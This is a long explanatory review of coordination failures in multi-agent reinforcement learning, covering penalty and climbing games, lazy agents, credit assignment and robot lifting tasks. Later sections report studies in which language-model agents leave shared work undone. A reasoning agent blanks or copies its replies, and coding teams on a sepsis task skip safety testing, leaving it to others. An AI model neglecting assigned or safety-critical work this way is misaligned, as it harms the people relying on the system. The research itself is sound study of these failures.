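*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested three leading methods of this kind, MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO, on the penalty game in episodes of 25 rounds. Without a penalty, all three earned the maximum of 250. At penalties of −25, −50, −75 and −100, each earned 50, which is the safe reward of 2 in every round. In the climbing game, they earned between 150 and 175 out of a possible 275.

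A preference for acting alone also appears in larger tasks. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) confirms an earlier finding that trained agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever the task allows one. Relative overgeneralisation would produce this pattern, but so could other causes, such as cooperation being harder to learn than acting alone.

### When exploration helps and when it harms

More exploration can help agents that never try lifting at the same time, because they can't otherwise discover the reward. In the penalty game, agents already have enough experience of the joint action. Two agents choosing at random both pick A in one of every nine rounds on average. Zhao and colleagues tested two general exploration methods, one of which adds noise to the learning signal, and agents using either method earned 50 at every penalty from −25 to −100. Exploring more doesn't help if the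 learner keeps averaging the good results with the bad.

How exploration fades matters more. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners on the penalty game for 3,000 rounds, with the penalty set at −100 and Boltzmann exploration. The temperature started at 5,000, and they multiplied it by a fixed factor after each round. The middle column below follows from those settings.

| Factor per round | Temperature falls below 1 after | Trials reaching a best outcome |
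|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 rounds | 0% |
| 0.99 | 848 rounds | 62% |
| 0.995 | 1,700 rounds | 84% |
| 0.997 | 2,835 rounds | 97% |
| 0.998 | More than 3,000 rounds | 73% |

The agents never succeeded with the fastest schedule, much as Claus and Boutilier had found at this penalty. With a slower schedule, they succeeded in almost every trial. With the slowest schedule, the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended, so the agents had not finished exploring.

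A slow schedule probably works here because the game has two best outcomes. If one agent chooses A slightly more often than C, its partner incurs fewer penalties with A than with C and shifts towards A too, which reinforces the first agent's tendency. Once both have dropped C, the penalty no longer arises, and A is better than B as long as the partner chooses A more than one-sixth of the time. This cannot happen in the climbing game, which may be why careful tuning achieved so little there.

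Exploration that never fades can undo coordination that agents have already achieved. Suppose both agents have learned to choose A in the penalty game, but each still picks an action at random with probability ε. A then averages 10(1 − 2ε/3) + kε/3, while B averages 2ε/3. A remains the better choice only if

ε < 30/(22 − k).

At a penalty of −10, the agents can explore up to 94% of the time. At −100, the limit is 25%.

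The more agents a team has, the more likely it is that at least one of them explores in a given round. If each agent explores 10% of the time, at least one explores in 19% of rounds in a team of two and in 65% of rounds in a team of ten. A lift that needs ten robots would therefore often fail even after every robot had learned to lift.

Exploration therefore helps when it makes partners more likely to act together. Zhao and colleagues also tested a box-pushing task that penalised agents for not pushing together. MAPPO received no reward, while CMAE, a method that trains a separate policy for exploring, received the maximum. However, CMAE used a table of values that grows exponentially, which makes it hard to use in larger tasks.

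Gupta and colleagues train agents on several related tasks at once, with different rewards and penalties, which changes what partners do during exploration. In the easier tasks, agents learn to attempt the capture together. They sometimes repeat this behaviour while exploring the harder task, so when one agent attempts a capture there, its partner is more likely to do the same. This raises the average reward for attempting a capture and lets agents learn tasks with larger penalties.

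## Inactive agents under a shared team reward

A partner's random exploration can make lifting look worse than it is. An agent's own exploration can have the same effect, because an agent that is still bad at a task may disrupt a teammate that has already mastered it. If the two share a reward, this disruption lowers the beginner's reward too, so the beginner may learn to do nothing.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent's inactivity under a shared team reward the "lazy agent" problem. Its example is a pair of simulated footballers who share a reward for every goal. When one has become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots produce fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and misses the practice that would have improved its shooting.

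### Laziness without a penalty

In Fetch, a task that Sunehag and colleagues designed, two agents carry objects across a grid. The team gets 3 points when either agent picks up an object and 5 when either delivers one, so a round trip is worth 8. Suppose a skilled agent working alone makes ten trips in a session, earning 80 points. If a beginner gets in its way, cutting it to seven trips, and completes none of its own, the team earns only 56, so the beginner gets more reward by standing aside. Two skilled agents might make 16 trips between them and earn 128. But the beginner has to complete more than three trips of its own before its practice raises the team's reward above 80, and training may stop it exploring long before that.

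The beginner has no selfish reason to stand still, since it shares a reward with its partner and saves no effort by doing so. Nor is it avoiding the risk described earlier, because its partner is completely reliable and a failed trip carries no penalty. It can still look like a free-rider from the outside, because it would become active again if its partner got worse and there was less to disrupt.

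Central control doesn't prevent inactive agents. Sunehag and colleagues tested a learner that saw what both agents saw and chose both their actions, and in one simple experiment it learned to use only one of them. Value decomposition did much better across their seven tasks, but it still produced a lazy agent in the version of Fetch where a single corridor joined the two sides of the grid. This fits the explanation, because an agent that is still learning gets in its teammate's way most in a narrow corridor.

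Agents that shared one neural network did well on the same map. Whatever one learned, the other learned too, so neither could fall behind. But sharing a network caused problems in a task where one agent received ten times as much reward as the other for the same item, because a single network had to fit two very different sets of values.

Sunehag and colleagues attribute laziness to partial observability, meaning that agents see only part of their surroundings. But the football example doesn't depend on partial observability, because a weak player who could see the whole pitch would still lower the team's score by shooting.

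### How a penalty makes it worse

Now suppose that the two robots lift boxes, and that the skilled one joins in whenever the beginner tries. The lift fails if the beginner mistimes it. A successful lift earns the team 1, and each attempt costs it 0.05 by interrupting the skilled robot's other work. If the beginner gets the timing right once in ten attempts, an attempt is worth

0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05,

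which is enough to keep it practising. With a penalty of 0.3 for each failure, an attempt is worth

0.1 − (0.9 × 0.3) − 0.05 = −0.22.

The penalty raises the success rate a beginner needs for practice to be worthwhile from 5% to 27%. The beginner has the most to learn, yet the penalty lowers its expected reward by 0.27 per attempt, compared with only 0.03 for a robot that already succeeds nine times in ten.

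Like a fearful agent, this beginner avoids lifting because attempts too often end in a penalty. But the failures come from its own lack of skill, so a more reliable partner wouldn't help.

### A causal definition of laziness

An agent can move around a lot and contribute nothing, so activity is a poor measure of laziness. In *Lazy Agents*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023) define a fully lazy agent by the effect of its actions on external states, meaning the parts of the world outside the agents, such as the box. They calculate this effect with do-calculus, a set of rules for working out what happens when someone sets a variable deliberately instead of just observing it. Observation alone can mislead, because a robot standing beside two busy ones will often be present when the box moves, even if it did nothing to move it.

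A simple way to write the condition is to compare the agent's action a with doing nothing. If s is the current situation and e′ is the next external state, the agent is fully lazy when

P(e′ | s, do(a)) = P(e′ | s, do(nothing)).

This definition measures a robot's influence, whether or not that influence is useful. A robot that drives in circles is therefore as lazy as one that stands still, but one that pushes the box the wrong way is not lazy.

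Any measure that assesses agents one at a time has trouble with joint tasks. If a box takes two robots to lift and only one tries, the box doesn't move, so trying has no more effect on it than standing still. Liu, Pu and colleagues also define laziness for whole teams, which makes it possible to count an effect that no member could have alone.

LAIES, the training method of Liu, Pu and colleagues, adds two intrinsic rewards, one for individual diligence and one for collaborative diligence. Intrinsic rewards are bonuses that the learning algorithm generates itself, on top of the task reward. Both measure the agents' influence on external states, using a learned model to predict how those states would have changed if the agents had acted differently. Liu, Pu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several tasks in which rewards are rare, including versions of simulated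 football and battles in the video game StarCraft. A bonus for influence suits such tasks because agents otherwise get little feedback. It is harder to help a robot that tries to lift a box alone and fails, because the robot receives the penalty but no bonus for individual influence.

### Counterfactual credit

Counterfactual credit also asks what would have happened if an agent had done nothing, but it measures the effect on the team's reward. If G is that reward, agent i's credit is

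Dᵢ = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, but with agent i doing nothing).

Researchers also call this a difference reward. In the box example, two of the three robots are needed to lift the box. The team receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and a shared penalty of 0.3 if only one robot lifts.

| Who lifts | Team reward | Credit for each lifter | Credit for each idle robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 0 |
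| One robot | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Two robots | 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When two robots lift, the idle one gets 0 instead of the team's reward of 1, so training no longer reinforces standing by.

The credits can misrepresent how much each robot contributed. When only two robots lift, both are needed, so each gets credit for the entire success and for avoiding the penalty. Their credits add up to 2.6, although the team earned only 1. When all three lift, each gets no credit because the other two could have lifted the box alone, even though the box wouldn't have moved if none of them had lifted. If lifting also took a little effort, all three credits would be slightly negative, and all three robots might learn to stop at the same time.

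The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. With three robots lifting, the first to join contributes −0.3, the second 1.3 and the third 0. Each robot is equally likely to be first, second or third, so each gets 1/3. The drawback is that the amount of calculation grows quickly with team size, since three robots can join in 6 orders and ten robots in over 3.6 million.

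Counterfactual credit also doesn't make a risky lift more attractive. The amount it subtracts depends only on what the other agents did, so the gap between an agent's own options stays the same. In the earlier example of two robots choosing at random among six actions, lifting averaged −0.083 and laziness −0.05. With counterfactual credit, lifting averages −0.033 and laziness 0. Lifting is still worse by 0.033, so the robots still learn to be lazy.

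A counterfactual reward does remove the noise from everyone else's actions, which matters most in large teams. Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024) used one in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots*. They trained groups of up to 200 microscopic robots, each driven by its own laser spot, to push a large object to a chosen position and orientation. The groups learned to do this, and could still do it when the number of robots changed or some malfunctioned. With so many robots pushing, any one of them usually makes a small difference, so the problems with indispensable and redundant agents are less severe than when a box won't move until a second robot arrives.

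Counterfactual credit can also be hard to calculate. Sunehag and colleagues point out that it requires knowledge of the state of the whole system, which agents often lack.

### When idleness helps the team

Sometimes a team does better if some of its members hold back. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained simulated robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they could easily block one another. Each robot's weighted rewards were 10 for picking up a pellet, 20 for delivering it and 0.5 for each step towards its goal. It lost 0.4 if it bumped into another robot while not carrying a pellet. The robots couldn't send messages, but each could detect virtual "pheromones" that showed where others had recently been and what they were doing.

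To train larger groups, Aina and Ha started with two robots, gradually added more, and let only one robot change its behaviour at a time. Their method coordinated up to eight robots, while MADDPG, a well-known alternative, failed with more than two. The robots ended up sharing the work unequally, which reduced congestion in the tunnel.

Suppose four robots deliver 20 pellets an hour, and a fifth would block the tunnel often enough to cut this to 18. The fifth robot is fully lazy by the causal definition if it stays outside, even though that is the best thing it can do. A bonus for influence would encourage it to enter, because blocking the tunnel also changes what happens to the pellets. Counterfactual credit correctly gives the robot −2 for entering and 0 for staying out.

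An idle agent is therefore a problem only if the team would gain from its help. In Fetch, a beginner is right to stand aside at its current level of skill, but the team would earn more if it learned. In a tunnel that is already full, even a perfectly trained fifth robot might not help.

### Hidden gifts

Agents can also fail to do something useful because neither they nor their partners can see that it is useful. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave two agents a locked door each and one key to share. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get a further 1 once both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent to open its door has to drop the key for the other. But the agents see only the nine squares around them, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left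 it there.

Once an agent has opened its door, it has no further use for the key. Keeping the key saves no effort, so the agent has no reason to free-ride, and dropping it carries no penalty. Yet agents trained with each of the nine learning methods that Malenfant and Richards tried opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With four of the methods, including VDN and QMIX, the agents stopped dropping the key. With MAPPO, they learned to open their own doors and then almost always kept the key.

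Part of the difficulty is that dropping the key helps only if the partner can already use it. If an untrained partner finds the key and opens its door in 2% of episodes, a well-timed drop is worth only 0.02 to the agent that drops it. If that agent drops the key too early, it can lose the 0.5 for its own door. But confusion about timing can't be the whole explanation, because the agents did no better when they were given information about whether their door was open and whether they held the key.

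Telling each agent what action it had just taken helped ordinary policy-gradient agents that learned separately. They then opened both doors far more often than random agents, though their results varied widely. The methods designed for teams still failed. In the later version of the paper, Malenfant and Richards describe a correction to the learning rule that made the separate learners more consistent and doesn't require access to the partner's policy.

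A counterfactual comparison should give the first agent a credit of 2.5 for dropping the key, because if it kept the key, the partner would lose 1.5 and the first agent would lose 1. COMA, which uses this kind of comparison, nevertheless failed. It has to estimate each action's value from experience, which contains very few episodes in which a dropped key led to two open doors.

### Language models that share a reward

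*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* describes a similar imbalance that develops between two language-model agents solving maths problems together. A planning agent breaks down the problem and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent works through the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. They take turns, and a training method called ReMA gives every turn the same reward, based on the final answer.

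The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding one of its replies from the model and checking how much this changed the model's prediction of the next reply. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. It often left its replies blank, or just copied or summarised what the planner had written, while the planner did nearly all the work. This happened even though the agents shared a network, because their separate instructions allowed one model to behave in two different ways.

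#### The proposed cause

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* traces the problem to a training step that divides each update by the number of turns to stop long exchanges from dominating. If two exchanges begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter exchange and 1/4 in the longer one. Training therefore reinforces whatever keeps exchanges short, and exchanges with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training.

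This explanation is less complete than the paper suggests, because the division favours laziness only when the answers are right. The paper states that training also penalises short exchanges less when the answer is wrong, but dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty for each turn larger, so wrong answers should push the agents towards longer exchanges.

#### The proposed cure

To fix this, the method removes the division, rewards replies that influence what comes next, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. It averages the influence scores over similar replies from different attempts to make them more reliable. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

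| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, trained with the cure | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA improved the average score despite the lazy agent, but the pair still did worse than a single trained agent. With the fix, both agents' influence grew during training and the pair overtook the single agent. In a further test, restoring the division lowered scores on all four benchmarks, for example from 52.3 to 47.9 on a set of Olympiad problems. This is good evidence that the division does harm, though the test measured scores and not laziness.

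Poor credit assignment is a better explanation for the reasoning agent's inactivity than free-riding in the usual sense or avoiding a penalty. If the explanation based on the division is right, extra turns reduce the reward for both agents, so neither can gain by leaving the work to the other. Lone attempts were not penalised either.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Language-model agents can neglect shared work even when they haven't been trained together. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but have more trouble as peers with no clear hierarchy.

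In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. One task was to write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The other task was to build a news recommender, and the articles that attracted the most views were mostly misinformation.

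The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught in the first task, and the percentage of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent running on the same Anthropic model.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
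| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

A more capable model didn't reliably make the team safer. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to leave a problem to others when several of them could act. They used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the lead only from 12 points to 10. The researchers observed the behaviours but did not control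 them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

Several remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average but the news score by less than 2. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. This combination raised the sepsis score by 32 points and the news score by 9.

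This is the closest of these cases to free-riding. One agent is enough to test the system, so each can leave the job to the other eight, and some agents said that a problem was for someone else to fix. But the agents had nothing to gain by saving effort, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest more simply that agents keep to the tasks they are given. That is often what users want, but it leaves nobody to check the whole system. Fear of a failed attempt doesn't explain the inaction, since there was no penalty for testing the software or trying to fix it.

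### Stalling in larger teams

Agents that serve different people can also fall idle as a group grows. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent to run their computing jobs overnight, and the agents shared a budget too small for all the jobs. Each team's score was the value of the jobs it completed, as a percentage of the best possible result.

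| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

In teams that could send messages, the share of agents that ever did anything fell sharply as teams grew from 4 agents to 16, from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 and rose only slightly, from 3.3 to 4, with GPT-5.6-sol. Low scores in larger teams were also associated with late starts and, especially, with spending on jobs that the agents never finished.

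These agents had no shared reward, so they weren't lazy agents in Sunehag and colleagues' sense. Free-riding is also unlikely, because one agent's work doesn't complete another user's jobs, and an agent that does nothing lets its own user down. Agents may have held back for fear of wasting tokens on jobs the budget couldn't cover, but the experiment didn't test this. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams' results at every size. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than a single agent serving everyone.

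In a simulated clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. Each agent represented a patient who needed an urgent appointment, and the calendar was full, so booking one meant moving someone else's routine visit. In the harder scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. The agent handling the case had all of these facts for 57% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. Many of these patients got a later appointment instead, because the agent didn't move a routine visit.

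Paliskara and colleagues remedied this with more specific instructions. They told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and make the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams then booked the urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced one in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5%. A single agent handling every caller without these instructions did so in 84.3%.

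## Lifting experiments

The language-model agents that left shared work undone faced no penalty for trying. Simulated lifting tasks penalise failed attempts, so they test more directly whether a penalty stops agents from acting together and whether a better learning method can overcome this. Liu and colleagues designed four such tasks to test AVGM, their training method.

### Four tasks on a grid

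In "lift", agents walk across a small grid to a cargo, and at least two of them must lift it at the same time. "Triplelift" needs at least three. "Pursuit" replaces the cargo with prey that at least two predators must attack together. "Tiger" is a harder version of pursuit in which attacks reduce the prey's health and eventually kill it, though it regains some health at every step. Dead prey bring no further reward, so the predators do best if they attack healthy prey together and leave weakened prey to recover.

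| Task | Agents | Grid | Reward for joint action | Penalty for failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 3 | 6 × 6 | 1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Triplelift | 3 | 6 × 6 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Pursuit | 4 | 7 × 7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Tiger | 4 | 7 × 7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Liu and colleagues compared AVGM with four existing methods: QPD, Shapley, Weighted QMIX and MAVEN. QPD divides credit by tracing how much each agent contributed to the predicted team value. Shapley estimates Shapley values with a single central network, and MAVEN makes agents commit to one pattern of exploration for a long stretch.

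Each method was trained five times, with different random seeds. Only AVGM solved the lift task at every penalty. MAVEN and Weighted QMIX solved it at larger penalties than the other two methods, but also failed at a penalty of 0.3.

A penalty of 0.3 is not obviously large enough to have this effect. Suppose all three agents are beside the same cargo, and each chooses at random among six actions. The chance that at least one of an agent's two partners lifts is 11/36. Lifting is then the better choice if the penalty is below 0.67 when the team shares it, or below 0.40 when only the lone lifter is penalised. With one partner beside the cargo, those limits fall to 0.25 and 0.20, and with no partner there, every attempt fails. The agents probably learned to avoid lifting from attempts made before enough of them had reached the cargo.

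In triplelift, the penalty is so small that it should rarely deter the agents. Discovering the reward is harder, because three agents choosing at random among six actions lift together only once in 216 attempts on average. AVGM solved this task too, while the other methods did worse as cooperation became harder to achieve.

AVGM was also the only method to learn the best behaviour in pursuit. In tiger, the other four methods failed because agents that were still exploring attacked too much and killed all the prey before they had learned to cooperate. This is almost the opposite of the reason they failed in lift.

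### How AVGM works

An ordinary value for lifting combines how good a joint lift is with how often partners have taken part. AVGM separates the two in four steps.

1. During training, a network called a critic learns a value for each combination of an agent's own action and the actions of the agents it can see. Lifting can therefore have a high value if the partner lifts and a low one if it doesn't. A second critic learns the value of each action for an agent with nobody in view. A mixing network like the one in QMIX combines the agents' values into a team value, which training adjusts to fit the team's rewards.
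2. The second critic supplies the lazy action, which is whatever works best for an agent on its own. Lone lifts bring a penalty, so this is normally something like staying still.
3. The algorithm finds the combination of actions with the highest value and assumes that the partners will do their part in it. It then scores each of the agent's actions by how much better it would do than the lazy action.
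4. A separate network learns to predict these scores from the agent's own observations. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. If it can see nobody, it relies on what it learned from the second critic.

Suppose two robots are beside a box, with a reward of 1 and a shared penalty of 0.3. Their best combination is to both lift. If the partner lifts, lifting brings 1 and staying still brings −0.3, so lifting scores 1.3 and staying still scores 0. These scores don't depend on how often the partner has lifted. A larger shared penalty makes lifting look better, because a robot that stays still would spoil its partner's lift.

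A lucky reward is less likely to distort learning in AVGM than in a method that records only the best reward from each action. AVGM is optimistic only about the partners' actions, and its critic still averages over random outcomes.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, under their decomposition, each agent's part of the best joint action is the best reply to what the other agents do. But this property doesn't distinguish the joint lift from staying still, which is also the best reply to a partner that stays still. AVGM reaches the better outcome because of its optimistic assumption.

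Checking every combination of actions would take too long in a large group. AVGM therefore trains an encoder to sort the other agents' actions into 32 categories according to their effect on rewards. If a lift needs four agents, for example, it makes no difference which of the other three stays still. In a test with three agents around one cargo, the encoder learned to recognise cases where the other two both lifted or both moved before it learned to recognise the mixed cases.

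Optimism can lead to repeated penalties if the partners don't learn in the same way. An AVGM agent paired with a robot that never lifts would keep lifting and incurring the penalty, because its scores don't take the partner's record into account. Optimism also doesn't determine which cargo to lift when two are equally good. Liu and colleagues found that the agents' estimates of the best achievable value moved apart at first and then drew closer together over training, but agents with similar estimates can still head for different cargoes.

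### Removing parts of the method

Liu and colleagues tested two reduced versions of AVGM in lift to find out which parts of the method matter. Both did about as well as the full method without a penalty, but much worse at a penalty of 0.3.

One version compared each action with the lazy action given what the partners actually did, instead of assuming they would cooperate. This version's failure is unsurprising because it is close to ordinary counterfactual credit, which doesn't make a risky lift more attractive.

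The other version kept the optimistic assumption but didn't subtract the value of the lazy action. Its failure is harder to explain, because the subtraction lowers every action's score in a given situation by the same amount and so can't change which action scores highest. Subtracting may make the scores vary less between situations, and so easier for a network to learn, but the experiment didn't test this.

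Tests in pursuit supported the decision to include only visible agents. Including every agent gave about the same result, while ignoring a random half of the visible agents made performance considerably worse. The encoder worked about equally well with 16 to 40 categories, but 8 were too few.

Liu and colleagues also trained teams of up to 12 agents in lift and pursuit. The final results were similar at every size, and larger teams learned to cooperate earlier. This is useful evidence that the method can handle many agents, but not that it can handle lifts that need many agents, because two agents were still enough for a lift and each extra agent was another possible partner. In pursuit and tiger, trained agents could also work in teams of three to five without retraining.

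The comparison with other methods is limited. Liu and colleagues designed all four tasks themselves, and they report the results mainly as learning curves, so the exact size of AVGM's advantage is hard to determine. They didn't test lenient or hysteretic learners, coordination-graph methods, or two methods they criticise, QTRAN and the multi-task method of Gupta and colleagues. A simpler method might therefore have solved the same tasks.

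### A two-arm lift that needed only one arm

On the grid, a lift either succeeds or fails, but a physical object can also be partly lifted, which makes it harder to write a reward that requires everyone's help. In *CLAS*, Aljalbout, Karl and van der Smagt (2022) trained simulated robot arms to lift a pot with a handle on each side. They found that one arm could earn the maximum under the task's original reward by tilting the pot and raising it slightly, because the reward allowed a tilt of up to 30 degrees and required a height of only 0.1 metres. The second arm could have stayed idle without reducing the team's reward, which left room for free-riding in a task meant to require both arms.

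Aljalbout and colleagues reduced the permitted tilt to 10 degrees and gave the full reward only for lifts above 0.35 metres. They also removed the grippers and attached each arm to its handle from the start. They then controlled the arms by hand and confirmed that one arm couldn't do the task alone.

These changes prevent free-riding, but attaching the arms also makes it less risky for one arm to try alone. An arm that moves too early may tilt the pot and lose some reward, but it can't lose its grip, and the other arm can catch up a moment later.

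The training method, also called CLAS, makes the arms less likely to choose conflicting actions. It learns a set of shared actions that describe what should happen to the pot, such as moving it upwards. Every arm chooses a shared action using the same policy and the same information about the pot. Each arm's own decoder then turns that action into movements of the arm's joints.

With two arms, CLAS did slightly better than a single controller. With four arms and a heavier pot, it was the only method that Aljalbout and colleagues judged to have solved the task. The gap was smaller between the best training runs, in which arms that had learned separate policies with a shared critic also lifted the pot in all ten trials. But when the experimenters disturbed the pot with fairly strong random forces, those arms succeeded in only four trials, while CLAS still succeeded in all ten.

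### Agreeing on a direction

After the lift, robots still have to agree on where to carry the object. In *A Cordial Sync*, Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020) had two simulated agents carry a television through a living room to its stand. The agents began each episode already holding it, and each had 13 possible actions, including moving itself, moving the television, and waiting. Only 16 of the 169 possible pairs of actions (9.5%) were compatible. With three agents, 2.1% of the possible combinations were compatible.

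If the two agents chose incompatible actions, both actions failed and each agent received a penalty of 0.02. Each agent also received a reward of 1 whenever the television got closer to the stand than it had been before, and a penalty of 0.01 at every step.

With these payoffs, the penalty for failure should do little to deter an agent from trying to move the television. If the partner chooses at random, an attempt to carry the television in a particular direction fails 12 times in 13. But waiting also fails 9 times in 13, because it succeeds only if the partner waits too or moves itself rather than the television. The attempt therefore adds only 3/13 × 0.02 to the average penalty and gives a 1/13 chance of moving the television. It is worthwhile if a successful move has more than a 6% chance of bringing the television closer.

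The main difficulty is choosing the same direction. Suppose two agents could go either left or right around a sofa. If each chooses independently, with equal probability, they agree only half the time, whereas basing their choices on the same coin toss ensures that they always agree. SYNC, the method Jain and colleagues propose, works similarly. The agents exchange short messages, then use a shared stream of random numbers to select one of several joint strategies. Each agent draws its action from its part of that strategy.

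The table shows how often the agents delivered the television. The three-agent test used a simplified grid instead of camera images.

| | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, no messages | 16% | – |
| Independent choices, with messages | 33% | 0% |
| SYNC | 59% | 58% |
| One central controller | 65% | 35% |

With three agents, the central controller did worse than SYNC, although it received everything the agents observed. Jain and colleagues suggest that it learned too slowly because it had to choose among 2,197 combinations of actions.

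Adding a training term that pushes agents towards compatible pairs of actions raised SYNC's success rate from 49% to 59%, but lowered that of independent agents from 33% to 10%. The term encourages agents to spread their choices evenly over the compatible pairs. Agents that share a random number can do this and still match, but when independent agents each spread their own choices evenly, most of the resulting pairs are incompatible.

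### Agents that try too often

Penalising lone attempts doesn't always make agents passive. In the furniture-lifting task from *Two Body Problem*, agents that couldn't communicate tried to lift far too often. When Jain and colleagues repeated the task with agents that could neither see nor message each other, the pair succeeded in 15% of episodes and made about 25 failed pickups per episode.

With a penalty of 0.1 for each failed lift, the pair lost about 2.5 per episode. Successful lifts added about 0.3 on average, and finishing early avoided about another 0.4 in step penalties, so the pair would have scored higher if they had never tried to lift.

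This is probably because they had learned partly by imitation. *Two Body Problem* reports that training from scratch was infeasible, because agents often needed more than 60 actions to reach the television and received no reward until they lifted it together. The agents therefore imitated an expert program for the first 10,000 episodes, then learned from both the expert and their own rewards. The expert told both agents to lift as soon as both were in position. An agent that can't tell where its partner is can learn to lift by copying the expert, but can't learn to wait until its partner is in position.

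Messages reduced failed pickups to about 9 per episode and raised the success rate to 45%. SYNC reduced them further, to about 5, but its success rate was no better. At least 64% of action pairs are always valid in this task, so agents need to coordinate closely only at the moment of the lift.

### Staged training and team bonuses

More recent studies have trained robots to lift together reliably, but mostly by keeping the penalty for lone attempts small or making such attempts unnecessary. Designers often divide the training into stages so that the robots don't have to discover the whole task by chance.

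*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to plan the stages of a task and write a reward for each one. A model that can interpret images then checked the results and suggested improvements. One task was the two-arm pot lift, with stages such as approaching the handles, grasping them and raising the pot a little. The table gives the average success rate in the best three of five attempts.

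| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward supplied with the task | 1% |
| CRAFT's final rewards, without stages | 8% |
| Stages, without revising the rewards | 25% |
| Stages and revised rewards | 95% |

With the supplied reward, the arms learned to grasp the pot but not to lift it. They may have stopped there for much the same reason that the agents on the grid stopped lifting. Arms that leave the pot on the table can collect a reward for balance because the pot is level. An arm that lifts alone tilts the pot and risks losing that reward.

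One of CRAFT's revisions fits this explanation because it succeeded by making lifting more attractive compared with leaving the pot alone. In a stage that required a 5-centimetre lift, the pot never rose high enough, and the image model identified the lifting reward as too weak compared with the balance reward. CRAFT raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200, halved the weight on balance from 2 to 1, and stopped squaring the height. If the lifting reward is simply the weight multiplied by the height in metres (squared before the revision), a 5-centimetre lift earned 0.2 before the revision, compared with 2 for balance, and 10 afterwards, compared with 1 for balance. After the revision, the arms lifted the pot.

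The 95% success rate alone can't prove that both arms lifted the pot. Choi and colleagues counted a lift as successful if the pot rose above 0.1 metres and tilted by no more than 30 degrees, the same thresholds that Aljalbout and colleagues had found too lenient. But passing the test with one arm can't have been very easy to learn, since arms trained with the supplied reward almost never passed.

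A bonus for acting together can also remove the risk, if each robot earns something for its own part as well. Shibata, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *DeReCo*, trained two wheeled robots to grasp and lift objects such as bars and boards. The reward has a weight of 4 for a robot's own grasp and a further 7.5 if both robots grasp at the same time. Suppose each of these terms equals 1 when a robot earns it. If q is the chance that the partner also grasps the object, grasping brings

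4 + 7.5q,

which is positive even when q is 0. The robot has no reason to wait for its partner, and none of the listed terms penalises a lone grasp. Lifting alone could still cost it something, because another term rewards the robots for keeping the object level.

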